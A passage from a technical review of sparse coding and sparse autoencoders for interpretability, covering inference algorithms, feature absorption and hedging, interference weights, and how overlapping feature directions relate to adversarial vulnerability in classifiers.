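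The sum is the cross-talk on feature $i$, calculated from the current estimates instead of the unknown true values. Features with a positive overlap inhibit one another, and features with a negative overlap raise one another's estimates. For the pair with overlap 0.6 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the steps are:

| Step | Estimate of feature 1 | Estimate of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 |
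| 3 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0 |

The estimates swing back and forth because each feature inhibits the other at the same time, but they settle after seven steps. The final value is 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty lowers it by $\lambda$, an effect called *shrinkage*.

Larger dictionaries need smaller steps. ISTA converges if the step size $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $G$. For a tight frame of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, that eigenvalue is about 21, so $\eta$ must be below about 0.09. A faster version called FISTA carries some momentum from each step to the next.

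Vafaii and colleagues tested how much the inhibition matters by removing the interactions between features from an iterative encoder. On artificial data with known features, the encoder learned a less accurate dictionary without these interactions, and the drop in accuracy was larger when the features overlapped more. Restoring only the inhibition recovered much of the accuracy, while restoring only the excitation activated nearly the whole dictionary without a comparable benefit.

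### Matching pursuit and basis pursuit

*Matching pursuit* chooses features one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, describe the procedure, which starts with the whole activation as the residual $r$:

1. Compute the inner product of the residual with every feature direction.
2. Choose the feature with the largest inner product, $c = w_j^\top r$.
3. Add $c$ to the estimate of that feature, and subtract $c\,w_j$ from the residual.
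4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Subtracting $c\,w_j$ lowers the reading of every other feature $i$ by $G_{ij}c$, so the inhibition again comes from the Gram matrix. In the example, matching pursuit selects feature 1 with $c = 1$. The subtraction lowers the reading of feature 2 from 0.6 to 0, and the procedure ends after one step.

Matching pursuit is less accurate if both features have the value 1. Both readings are then 1.6. If it starts with feature 1, it assigns that feature 1.6 and then gives feature 2 only 0.64. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* corrects this by recalculating the values of all the chosen features after each choice, which gives both features the correct value of 1.

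Neither version of matching pursuit can undo a wrong selection. Let $w_1 = (1,0,0)$, $w_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $w_3 = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$, and suppose only the first two features are present, each with value 1. The input is then $(1,1,0)$, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.2, so matching pursuit selects the absent third feature first. Two steps are then not enough to find both features that are present.

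*Basis pursuit*, the decoder of Donoho and Elad, avoids such early commitments. It finds the exact reconstruction whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which is the limit of sparse coding as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. In the three-dimensional example, only the correct list reproduces the activation, so basis pursuit finds it.

With the three directions at 120 degrees, every overlap is −½, so the loop works by excitation. When the first two features are present at value 1, their tied readings are only ½ each. With $\eta = 1$ and a negligible penalty, their estimates raise each other from ½ to ¾ to ⅞ and approach 1, restoring the half that negative cross-talk removed from each reading. The estimate of the third feature stays at zero. When all three features are present at value 1, the activation is zero, so all three estimates stay at zero.

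### One learned pass

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces the loop with a single step whose weights it learns from data:

$$\hat f = \sigma(V^\top h + b), \qquad \hat h = W\hat f.$$

Training adjusts the encoder directions $V$, the biases $b$ and the dictionary $W$ together to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ using few active entries. Many versions also subtract a constant from $h$ and add it back at the end. The function $\sigma$ determines which entries are active. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this approach *amortized* inference, because training replaces a separate optimization for every activation.

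With $V = W$, $b = -\lambda$ and a ReLU, the encoder is exactly the first step of ISTA. In the example, it outputs 0.9 and 0.5, stopping before inhibition removes the false reading.

SAEs differ in how they select active entries:

- A *ReLU* keeps positive readings after adding the bias. Training adds a penalty on the sum of the values, which causes shrinkage.
- *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but it uses the same $k$ for simple and complicated inputs.
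- *JumpReLU* passes a reading unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

Bal measured shrinkage by keeping the same entries active in trained SAEs and refitting only their values. The values rose by 22.5% in an SAE with a penalty and changed by only 0.05% in a TopK SAE.

The table compares sparse coding at $\lambda = 0.1$ with the three rules applied to tied readings of the pair with overlap 0.6.

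| True values | Tied readings | ReLU, bias −0.6 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 | TopK, $k = 1$ | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (1.2, 2) | (0.6, 1.4) | (1.2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.9) |
| (1, 0.8) | (1.48, 1.4) | (0.88, 0.8) | (1.48, 1.4) | (1.48, 0) | (0.94, 0.74) |

A fixed threshold fails when a strong feature produces cross-talk above the threshold, and TopK fails when the number of active features differs from $k$. TopK compares readings with one another, but it doesn't subtract the cross-talk from the ones it keeps.

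An untied encoder can remove cross-talk without iterating if few enough features are involved, as with the two directions at 60 degrees. More generally, if the directions in a support are linearly independent, each feature in it has an encoder direction that is orthogonal to the other features' directions but not to its own.

Each support needs its own encoder directions, but an SAE has only one encoder direction per feature. In the 120-degree arrangement, reading feature 1 when feature 2 is also active requires $v_1 = (1, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$, while reading it when feature 3 is also active requires $(1, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$. The average of the two is $(1, 0)$, the tied readout, which halves the signal in both cases. If feature 1 occurs mostly with feature 2, a direction closer to $(1, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$ has a lower average error but a higher error when feature 1 occurs with feature 3.

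### Where an SAE puts the cross-talk

Costa and Tolooshams worked out how the parts of an SAE can compensate for cross-talk. Let $r = h - W\hat f$ be the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction. For an active entry, $\hat f_i = v_i^\top h + b_i$. Replacing $h$ with $W\hat f + r$ gives

$$0 = (M_{ii} - 1)\,\hat f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\hat f_j + b_i + v_i^\top r,$$

where $M = V^\top W$. Any cross-talk in the sum must therefore be balanced by one of the other terms, or the weights $M_{ij}$ must be small. The equation leads to four mechanisms, each of which Costa and Tolooshams isolated by relaxing one restriction on the SAE. They assumed that the values on each support are close to those with the least reconstruction error.

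A sparse encoder can separate features by making their directions perpendicular. When the encoder and decoder share the same directions, each of length 1, and there is no bias, cross-talk is the only source of error, so exact recovery requires it to be zero on every input. If a group of entries is active together with enough different combinations of values, their directions must therefore be perpendicular. Entries that are never active together can still overlap.

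**Bias.** A learned bias can cancel the average cross-talk on the inputs where entry $i$ is active:

$$b_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat f_j \mid i \text{ active}].$$

**Gain.** If the encoder direction can differ in length from $w_i$, so that $v_i = \alpha_i w_i$, the encoder can scale down a reading that is too high on average. Suppose an entry has an average value of 1 and average cross-talk of 0.25. Either a bias of −0.25 or a gain of 0.8 corrects the average reading. But on an input where the value is 1 and the cross-talk is 0.5, the reading is still too high, at 1.25 with the bias or 1.2 with the gain.

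An untied encoder can keep $M_{ij}$ small even when $G_{ij}$ is large, so the dictionary can keep overlapping directions for entries that are active together.

To test these predictions, Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on activations from the eighth layer of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 entries and $k = 40$. They used TopK, JumpReLU and two variants of TopK called BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK sets the number of active entries per batch instead of per input, and Matryoshka also trains smaller nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation. They looked for the same changes within each type and did not rank the types.

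In the most restricted SAEs, the total squared overlap between dictionary entries rose during training, while squared effective interference, which weights each overlap by how strongly the two entries are active together, fell from its peak. Training therefore separated the pairs that were active together without making the dictionary more orthogonal overall. This is consistent with the first mechanism, although the mathematical result behind it covers only small training steps on two active entries.

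The learned biases and gains also followed the predictions. For TopK and BatchTopK, the average discrepancy was 0.04 to 0.05 for biases and 0.03 to 0.06 for gains. For Matryoshka and JumpReLU, it was 0.11 to 0.15, so the assumption about reconstruction error was less accurate for those two.

Untying had the largest effect. Feature pairs that were strongly active together tended to have positive overlaps in the dictionary, but their cross-talk weights $M_{ij}$ stayed near zero. The absolute values of the cross-terms summed to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's mean squared length, but positive and negative terms partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of about 15–25%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the positive terms add about 32% and the negative terms subtract about 12%.

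SAEs do not generally achieve low effective interference. Even in the tied SAEs, a small net contribution often came from large positive and negative terms that cancelled, especially with JumpReLU.

### The amortization gap

The *amortization gap* is the difference between the values a learned encoder produces and the best sparse values for the same activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if two or more features can be active at once, an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity applied to each entry separately must have this gap, even when the dictionary allows exact recovery.

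In an overcomplete dictionary, no function of a single score $v^\top h$ can usually return the correct value of feature 1 for every input. Raising feature $j$ from 0 to 1 while feature 1 stays fixed changes the score by $v^\top w_j$, but the function's output must stay the same. If $v^\top w_j \neq 0$, two slightly different values of feature 1 produce overlapping ranges of scores, and the function would have to return two answers for the same score. So $v$ must be perpendicular to every other feature direction. Those directions usually span the whole space, so $v$ must be 0, which makes the score 0 for every input.

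Vafaii and colleagues proved a related result for noisy activations and features that are either present or absent. If feature $i$'s direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another feature's direction, no function of a single score gives the exact probability that feature $i$ is present. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, whose selection depends on all the scores. But even when TopK selects the right entries, it takes each value from a single score, so the values cannot be exact on every support.

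These proofs show that the gap exists, but not that it is large. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse values for each activation. To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues used artificial data in which 16 features shared 8 dimensions and three features were active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true feature values.

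When the true dictionary was known, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) encoder. Optimizing the feature values separately for each input, starting from the SAE's estimates, gave the highest score. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding estimated the feature values more than 10% better than the other methods, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's.

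The advantage of iteration did not extend to interpretability in a language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 entries in 768 dimensions. They then used another language model to describe 500 entries from each and predict from the descriptions when the entries would be active. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative method with 100 steps, and 0.83 for an encoder with one hidden layer. The iterative method also had the highest reconstruction error, though it used fewer active entries. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned it well enough, so the comparison is weak evidence against iteration. It better supports the claim that more complex encoders don't necessarily produce less interpretable features.

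### Putting the loop back

Costa, Fel and colleagues built matching pursuit into an SAE's encoder and trained the dictionary through its steps. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, because $w_j^\top(r - (w_j^\top r)\,w_j) = 0$. It may not stay perpendicular to directions chosen earlier, but in practice it often nearly did.

The matching-pursuit SAE was designed for hierarchies of features, in which "dog" implies "animal". In the underlying model of such features, directions at different levels are perpendicular, while those at the same level can overlap. On artificial data of this kind, the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both patterns, but the standard SAEs tested did not. It can also run for more steps after training. Each step lowers the squared reconstruction error by $(w_j^\top r)^2$, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse, whereas changing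 $k$ in a trained TopK SAE often does. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the same design handled strongly overlapping directions better than one-pass SAEs in small experiments on images of handwritten digits.

Matching pursuit is slower than a one-pass encoder. Computing the readings for all 16,384 entries in 768 dimensions takes about 12.6 million multiplications, which a one-pass encoder does once and 40 steps of matching pursuit do 40 times. Storing the Gram matrix would greatly reduce the computation in each later step, but the matrix has 268 million entries and takes about a gigabyte of memory. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on one graphics processor, about 140 times as many as the 13,000 that orthogonal matching pursuit processed.

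The same study found a clear benefit from the slower, iterative encoder. It kept each learned dictionary fixed, changed only the encoder, and measured how much of a language model's predictive performance remained when the reconstruction replaced the activation. For the study's most compressed dictionaries, this score rose by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* therefore recommends the trained encoder for live use and the iterative one for offline analysis of very compressed dictionaries.

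In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead traced most of the SAEs' error to the dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong. They tested SAEs on combinations of features that were absent from training. For example, they trained on features 1 and 2 together and on 2 and 3 together, then tested on 1 and 3. The SAEs did poorly on the new combinations. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's dictionary did not close the gap, but FISTA with the true dictionary was almost perfect at every size tested.

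The two findings are compatible because they come from measuring different things. A better search through a fixed dictionary can improve the reconstruction even if the directions are wrong, but it cannot recover a feature that the dictionary doesn't contain. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the values and updating the directions, gave Barin-Pacela and colleagues better dictionaries on small problems but failed when the number of features was large.

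Vafaii and colleagues changed both the inference and the learning rule. Their method, BeFOND, treats each feature as present or absent and repeatedly updates the probabilities using inhibition. Rare features normally learn slowly because their directions receive few updates, and BeFOND compensates for this. They compared it with other methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of up to 524,288 entries. One test measured how well a single entry detects a concept, and another measured whether an edit changes one attribute without disturbing others. The table gives the scores for the largest dictionaries, all trained on 50 million tokens.

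| Method | Detection with one entry | Selective editing |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND, 10 steps | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| best one-pass SAE on each test | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| another iterative method, 20 steps | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The last row shows that iteration alone does not explain BeFOND's advantage, since another iterative method scored below the one-pass SAEs. BeFOND also matched the detection score of an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens after training on about 6 million. This saves data but not necessarily computation. Each inference step multiplies by the dictionary about twice, so ten steps take roughly 20 times as much arithmetic as a one-pass encoder. Vafaii and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation.

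### When sparsity favours the wrong features

Correlated features can make a wrong dictionary score better than the right one. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions $w_a$ and $w_d$, that both have the value 1 when present, and that every dog is an animal. An input about a cat then has the activation $w_a$, and an input about a dog has $w_a + w_d$. Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

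| Dictionary | Values for a cat | Values for a dog | Sum of values for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_a$ and $w_d$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $w_a$ and $(w_a + w_d)/\sqrt2$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses fewer active entries and its values have a smaller sum, so both TopK selection and a penalty on the values favour it. But its "animal" entry stays at zero for dogs. An untied encoder can produce this behaviour with the direction $w_a - w_d$, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

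Chanin and colleagues called this error *feature absorption*, because the specific entry absorbs the general one. According to Bal's summary of their findings, it occurs in SAEs trained on language models, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not eliminate it. Better inference would not help either, because once matching pursuit has chosen the second dictionary's "dog" entry, the residual is zero and it does not add "animal".

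Another error, *feature hedging*, occurs when an SAE has fewer entries than features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the SAE has one entry for both. The entry has the same activation whenever feature 1 is present, and feature 2 is present on half of those inputs. The average squared error on those inputs is ½ if the entry contributes only $w_1$, but ¼ if it contributes $w_1 + \tfrac12 w_2$. Minimizing the reconstruction loss therefore mixes part of feature 2 into the entry for feature 1, so the entry's direction has a cosine of only 0.89 with $w_1$.

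Hedging occurs when features are correlated and the dictionary has too few entries. If the features were independent, feature 2 would have the same average whether or not feature 1 was present, and a constant added to every reconstruction could account for that average. Adding entries can also reduce hedging, because feature 2 can then have its own entry. Absorption differs because it lowers the sparsity penalty even when the dictionary has room for every feature.

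### Does a good reconstruction identify the features?

The two dictionaries for "animal" and "dog" have the same reconstruction error, so a low error cannot show which is right. This is an example of a general ambiguity. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $A$,

$$Wf = (WA)(A^{-1}f),$$

so a different dictionary with different values always gives the same activations. Sparsity rules out most choices of $A$, because $A^{-1}f$ usually has many non-zero values. In the absorption example, however, the wrong values are sparser than the right ones.

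Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of *identifiability*. If the dictionary is known, compressed sensing gives conditions under which an activation determines its sparse feature values. Determining the dictionary from activations alone is harder and requires the features to be sparse and to occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Inputs with the activation $w_d$ alone would remove the ambiguity, because the second dictionary could not reconstruct them with non-negative values. But every dog is an animal, so such inputs never occur, and more data of the same kind would not help.

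Shi and colleagues review theoretical results on whether SAEs recover the true features. Chen and others proved that a modified SAE does so under a particular model of the activations. Cui and others found that, in the cases they could solve exactly, standard SAEs do so only when the features are extremely sparse. Such guarantees apply to a language model only if its activations meet the assumptions, which is hard to check when the features are unknown. Common evaluations also leave doubt about whether an SAE has found the true features. In an experiment by Korznikov and others that Shi and colleagues cite, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

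An SAE can learn a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model with 22 well-represented features in eight dimensions and matched each feature to the dictionary entry with the largest absolute cosine. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a match of at least 0.90, but for two of them the matched entry was never active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22 features. One cause was antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions. A single entry can match both features by absolute cosine, but an encoder that passes only positive values responds to just one.

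The same ambiguity limits what the pattern in the Pythia SAEs can show. In the correct dictionary for "animal" and "dog", the two entries are perpendicular and often active together, while in the dictionary with absorption, their overlap is 0.71 but they are never active together. Effective interference is therefore zero in both. If absorption became more common during training, overlap would rise without increasing effective interference, so the trends that Costa and Tolooshams observed could occur whether or not the SAEs had found the right features. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that their measure describes a learned decomposition and cannot detect absorption by itself.

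## What has been measured in trained networks?

Most measurements of interference in language models use SAE dictionaries, which are only estimates of the model's own features, as the "animal" and "dog" example shows. Toy networks and the output layers of classifiers avoid this problem because their weights give the feature directions exactly.

### Published dictionaries compared with random ones

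Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published weight matrices. Twenty-four were SAE dictionaries for Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 language models. The other 16 came from LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolution with attention, and contained the directions that its neurons add to the activation. The matrices had 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85.3 times as many columns as dimensions. The researchers again rescaled every column to length 1, computed the same ratio as for random dictionaries (the least total cross-talk divided by the floor), and compared each matrix with a random dictionary of the same shape.

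The 40 published matrices had ratios of 1.0055 to 1.2018, while the random dictionaries had ratios of at most 1.0005. Even the largest excess is modest, since 20% more squared cross-talk makes the typical cross-talk weight only about 10% larger.

The excess looks larger when counted in active features. In the published matrices, the leverage ceiling on the collision frontier guarantees a failure at 13 to 45 active features, which is 4 to 40 fewer than in their random controls. One feature with low leverage is enough to cause such a drop. For example, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a feature with half the average leverage lowers the guaranteed failure point from 30 active features to 21. The ratio and the failure point both come from the same leverages, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

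A dictionary's layer mattered more than its size. The highest ratio, 1.2018, was at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, while the ratio at that model's last layer was 1.0178. Other model families did not show the same pattern across layers. In Pythia-160M, the ratios were 1.067, 1.075 and 1.073 for dictionaries with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 times as many entries as dimensions.

Most of the excess seems to depend on what the language model learned rather than on the process of fitting an SAE. The research group EleutherAI had released SAEs for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, along with SAEs trained in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs for the random copy had ratios of 1.0038 to 1.0065. The SAEs for the trained model had higher ratios in all ten layers, the lowest being 1.0105. Fitting may contribute a little, because the SAEs for the random copy still had slightly higher ratios than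 a purely random dictionary.

Borobia and colleagues know of no other trained-and-random pair, so this explanation rests on one model. Dead entries could also account for part of the difference between the two sets of SAEs, if one set had more of them than the other. An SAE entry that never activates has no effect on any reconstruction, but its direction still contributes to $WW^\top$ and so changes the leverage of every other entry.

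The failure points also describe worst cases, so they don't measure how often a linear classifier would fail on text. At the number of entries these SAEs normally keep active, the leverage bound already rules out nearly every feature of the random controls.

### Small networks trained with different losses

To test what causes uneven leverage, Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and read the dictionaries directly from their weights. Each network encodes sparse features in $m$ neurons, applies a ReLU and computes its outputs with a linear readout. They trained some networks to minimize the squared error ($L^2$) and others to minimize the fourth power of the error ($L^4$). The table gives results for networks with twice as many features as dimensions. In the table, "frontier" means the lowest collision frontier of any feature.

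| Dimensions | Ratio to floor, $L^2$ | Ratio to floor, $L^4$ | Ratio to floor, untrained | Frontier, $L^2$ | Frontier, $L^4$ | Frontier, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

With the $L^2$ loss, there is at least one feature that no affine rule can detect once two features can be active at the same time. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to feature directions of very unequal length. Suppose, for example, that $w_1 = 0.3w_2 + 0.3w_3$. The activation for feature 1 alone is then a weighted average of three activations in which feature 1 is inactive, with weights of 40% on the empty input, 30% on $w_2$ and 30% on $w_3$. No affine rule can therefore detect feature 1, even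 if only one feature is ever active and no two features share a direction.

A short calculation suggests why the fourth power prevents this. If a network misses a feature with value 1, the error is 1 under either loss. If it represents the feature but produces false readings of 0.1 for 100 others, the squared errors total 1, but the fourth powers total only 0.01. The $L^4$ loss therefore favours representing every feature, even if this causes many small errors.

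Lower cross-talk did not always mean better task performance. When Borobia and colleagues fixed a random dictionary in 200 dimensions and trained only the readout, the trained readout had nearly twice the minimum possible cross-talk, but its training loss was 4.5 times lower than that of the readout with the least cross-talk. When they also trained the dictionary, the readout came within 2% of the minimum cross-talk and the loss was low.

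It is unclear whether these results extend to large models. In 50 dimensions, the $L^4$ frontier was 42% higher than that of an untrained network, but in 400 dimensions it was only 18% higher. Every network trained for 50,000 steps, so the wider ones may have needed more training.

In 400 dimensions, the same $L^4$ networks' own readouts reliably identified supports with two more active features than fitted linear probes could. These readouts are also linear functions of the neuron values the probes used, so the fitting procedure could have chosen them but didn't. A fitted probe can therefore fail because the search missed a good linear readout.

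### Connections that exist only because directions overlap

Overlap also affects the connections between features in different layers. If a layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $A$ and the next layer reads feature $i$ along $v_i$, the effective weight from feature $j$ to feature $i$ is $v_i^\top A w_j$. This weight can be nonzero just because the directions overlap, even if the connection is not useful to the network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary.

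Their main example is the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a density of 0.02. The network only has to return each feature's value, so it needs 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. The actual connections are the 10,000 entries of $W^\top W$, of which 9,900 are unneeded. If every direction has length 1, the floor from the Gram matrix requires the squares of the unneeded weights to add up to at least

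$$\frac{100 \times 80}{20} = 400.$$

The squares of the needed weights add up to only 100. A typical unneeded weight is about 0.2 in size, but there are 99 times as many unneeded weights as needed ones.

To tell the needed weights from the unneeded ones, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network from a different random seed and compared each weight across the two networks. The needed weights were clearly positive in both, while the unneeded weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2023 in a one-layer language model with SAE features. Olah and colleagues deliberately undertrained the toy networks because this matched the language model better. In fully trained versions, the needed weights agreed perfectly, and the unneeded ones became more regular but still did not all agree.

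There are at least two ways to define an interference weight. One is to compare the observed weights with ideal ones, roughly those the network would use if it had room for every feature separately, and count the difference as interference. Another is to set a weight to zero and measure how much the loss rises. If the loss hardly rises, or falls, the weight counts as interference.

The definitions can disagree. Suppose a feature's weight to itself is 0.7 and should be 1. Compared with the ideal, this needed connection has interference of −0.3, but removing the weight raises the loss, so the whole weight is real by the other definition. The definitions disagree in a different way when features are correlated. In the January and July example, a text about January has a reading of 1 for "mentions one of these months", and a third of that reading is cross-talk. An ideal network could do without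 the cross-talk weight, but removing it from the actual network makes the reading worse.

Ignoring all small weights works in the basic toy model, where the needed weights are much larger than the others. But Bricken and others found a feature for base64 text whose real and interfering weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues later reproduced this by training a network to compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(Af + v)$ for 128 features in 16 dimensions, where $A$ contains random connections of many different strengths. Random directions in 16 dimensions typically overlap by 0.25, so a cut-off high enough to remove interference of that size would also remove a real connection of strength 0.1.

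Measuring the loss for every weight takes too much computation in a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections between them, counting both directions. Olah and colleagues therefore tried scores that are easier to compute, such as how often a connection has an effect and how large that effect is on average. The scores looked more promising when judged by how much the selected weights reduced the loss than when judged by how many real weights they found. These tests used a toy model in which the researchers knew every feature. In a language model, an SAE entry that mixes two features can have a connection that neither feature would have alone.

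### Can an attacker exploit the overlaps?

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that makes a network give the wrong answer, even though the right answer stays the same. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and their cross-talk partly cancels. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the signs of the changes so that the cross-talk adds up.

Suppose that the attacker can add $\delta_j$ to each feature value, and that the list of changes has total length $\epsilon$. The tied reading of feature $i$ changes by $\sum_j G_{ij}\delta_j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible change is

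$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_j G_{ij}^2},$$

and the attacker achieves it by making each $\delta_j$ proportional to $G_{ij}$. In a random dictionary with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the square root is about 4.7. A change of length 0.11 is then enough to push an absent feature's reading above ½, and it changes most feature values by less than 0.001. With perpendicular directions, the attacker would need a change of length 0.5.

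Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition might be their primary cause. They trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions at feature densities from 1 down to 0.1, and attacked them with changes to the input a tenth as long as the average input. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, which give an attacker little cross-talk to use.

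They also tested causation in the opposite direction, using *adversarial training*, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. It reduced the number of features per dimension at a given density. In one pair of networks, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training. This comparison is useful because superposition changes while the density of the data stays fixed.

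The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18 image classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers better, which they took as a sign of less superposition. But activations confined to fewer dimensions could also be easier to reconstruct, whatever the number of features. In the last layer, about 126 SAE entries were active on clean images, compared with 351 under a strong attack. This increase would fit an attack that activates many overlapping features, but it could also occur because an SAE trained on ordinary images describes unusual activations badly.

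### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided SAEs by studying the directions that a classifier's last layer assigns to its classes. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input linearly into $m$ dimensions and computes a score for each class. To change the answer from class $a$ to class $b$, the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to

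$$w_i^\top(w_b - w_a),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of the class that the input supports. An attack can therefore alter evidence for a class unrelated to either $a$ or $b$, if its direction happens to overlap with theirs.

The average cosine similarity between the attacks found by gradient descent and the predicted attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is the predicted attack by definition. The controls are more convincing. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when the layer had one dimension per class, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed made the network steadily less robust.

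The geometry also explains why some attacks work on several networks. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same inner products and therefore the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data and compared networks trained from different random seeds. With independent inputs, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When correlations linked the classes in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the classes followed one circular pattern of co-activation, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

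In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues compared each attack's effect on the scores of other classes with the effect predicted from the class directions. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions before the last layer and 0.16 with ten. Some of this drop is expected from the change in dimension alone, because any successful attack must move the activation partly along $w_b - w_a$, and a random move that does so has an average cosine with that direction of 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The result for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is harder to explain this way, because the correlation was 0.61 in 20 dimensions, where the same calculation gives an average cosine of 0.18.

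Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar trend. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions accounting for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their main results concern overlap between classes and so do not establish that attacks on large models exploit overlapping features in earlier layers.

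### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training might be expected to reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this and found that it could go either way. They trained an SAE on each layer and calculated the share $s_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each entry. The number of *effective features* is then

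$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Big).$$

Four entries with equal shares count as four effective features, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in classifiers with two classes, sometimes doubling it, but often reduced the number in those with ten classes, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost effective features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network adds features for defence when it has spare capacity and drops them otherwise.

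This result conflicts with a universal reduction, but it may be compatible with the ResNet18 results of Gorton and Lewis. Their classifiers distinguished 1,000 kinds of image, whereas Bereska and colleagues trained the same type of network on only ten and found that its deeper layers gained effective features. The difference could be due to the harder task or to the measurements, since Gorton and Lewis used the SAE's reconstruction error and Bereska and colleagues used the distribution of its activity.

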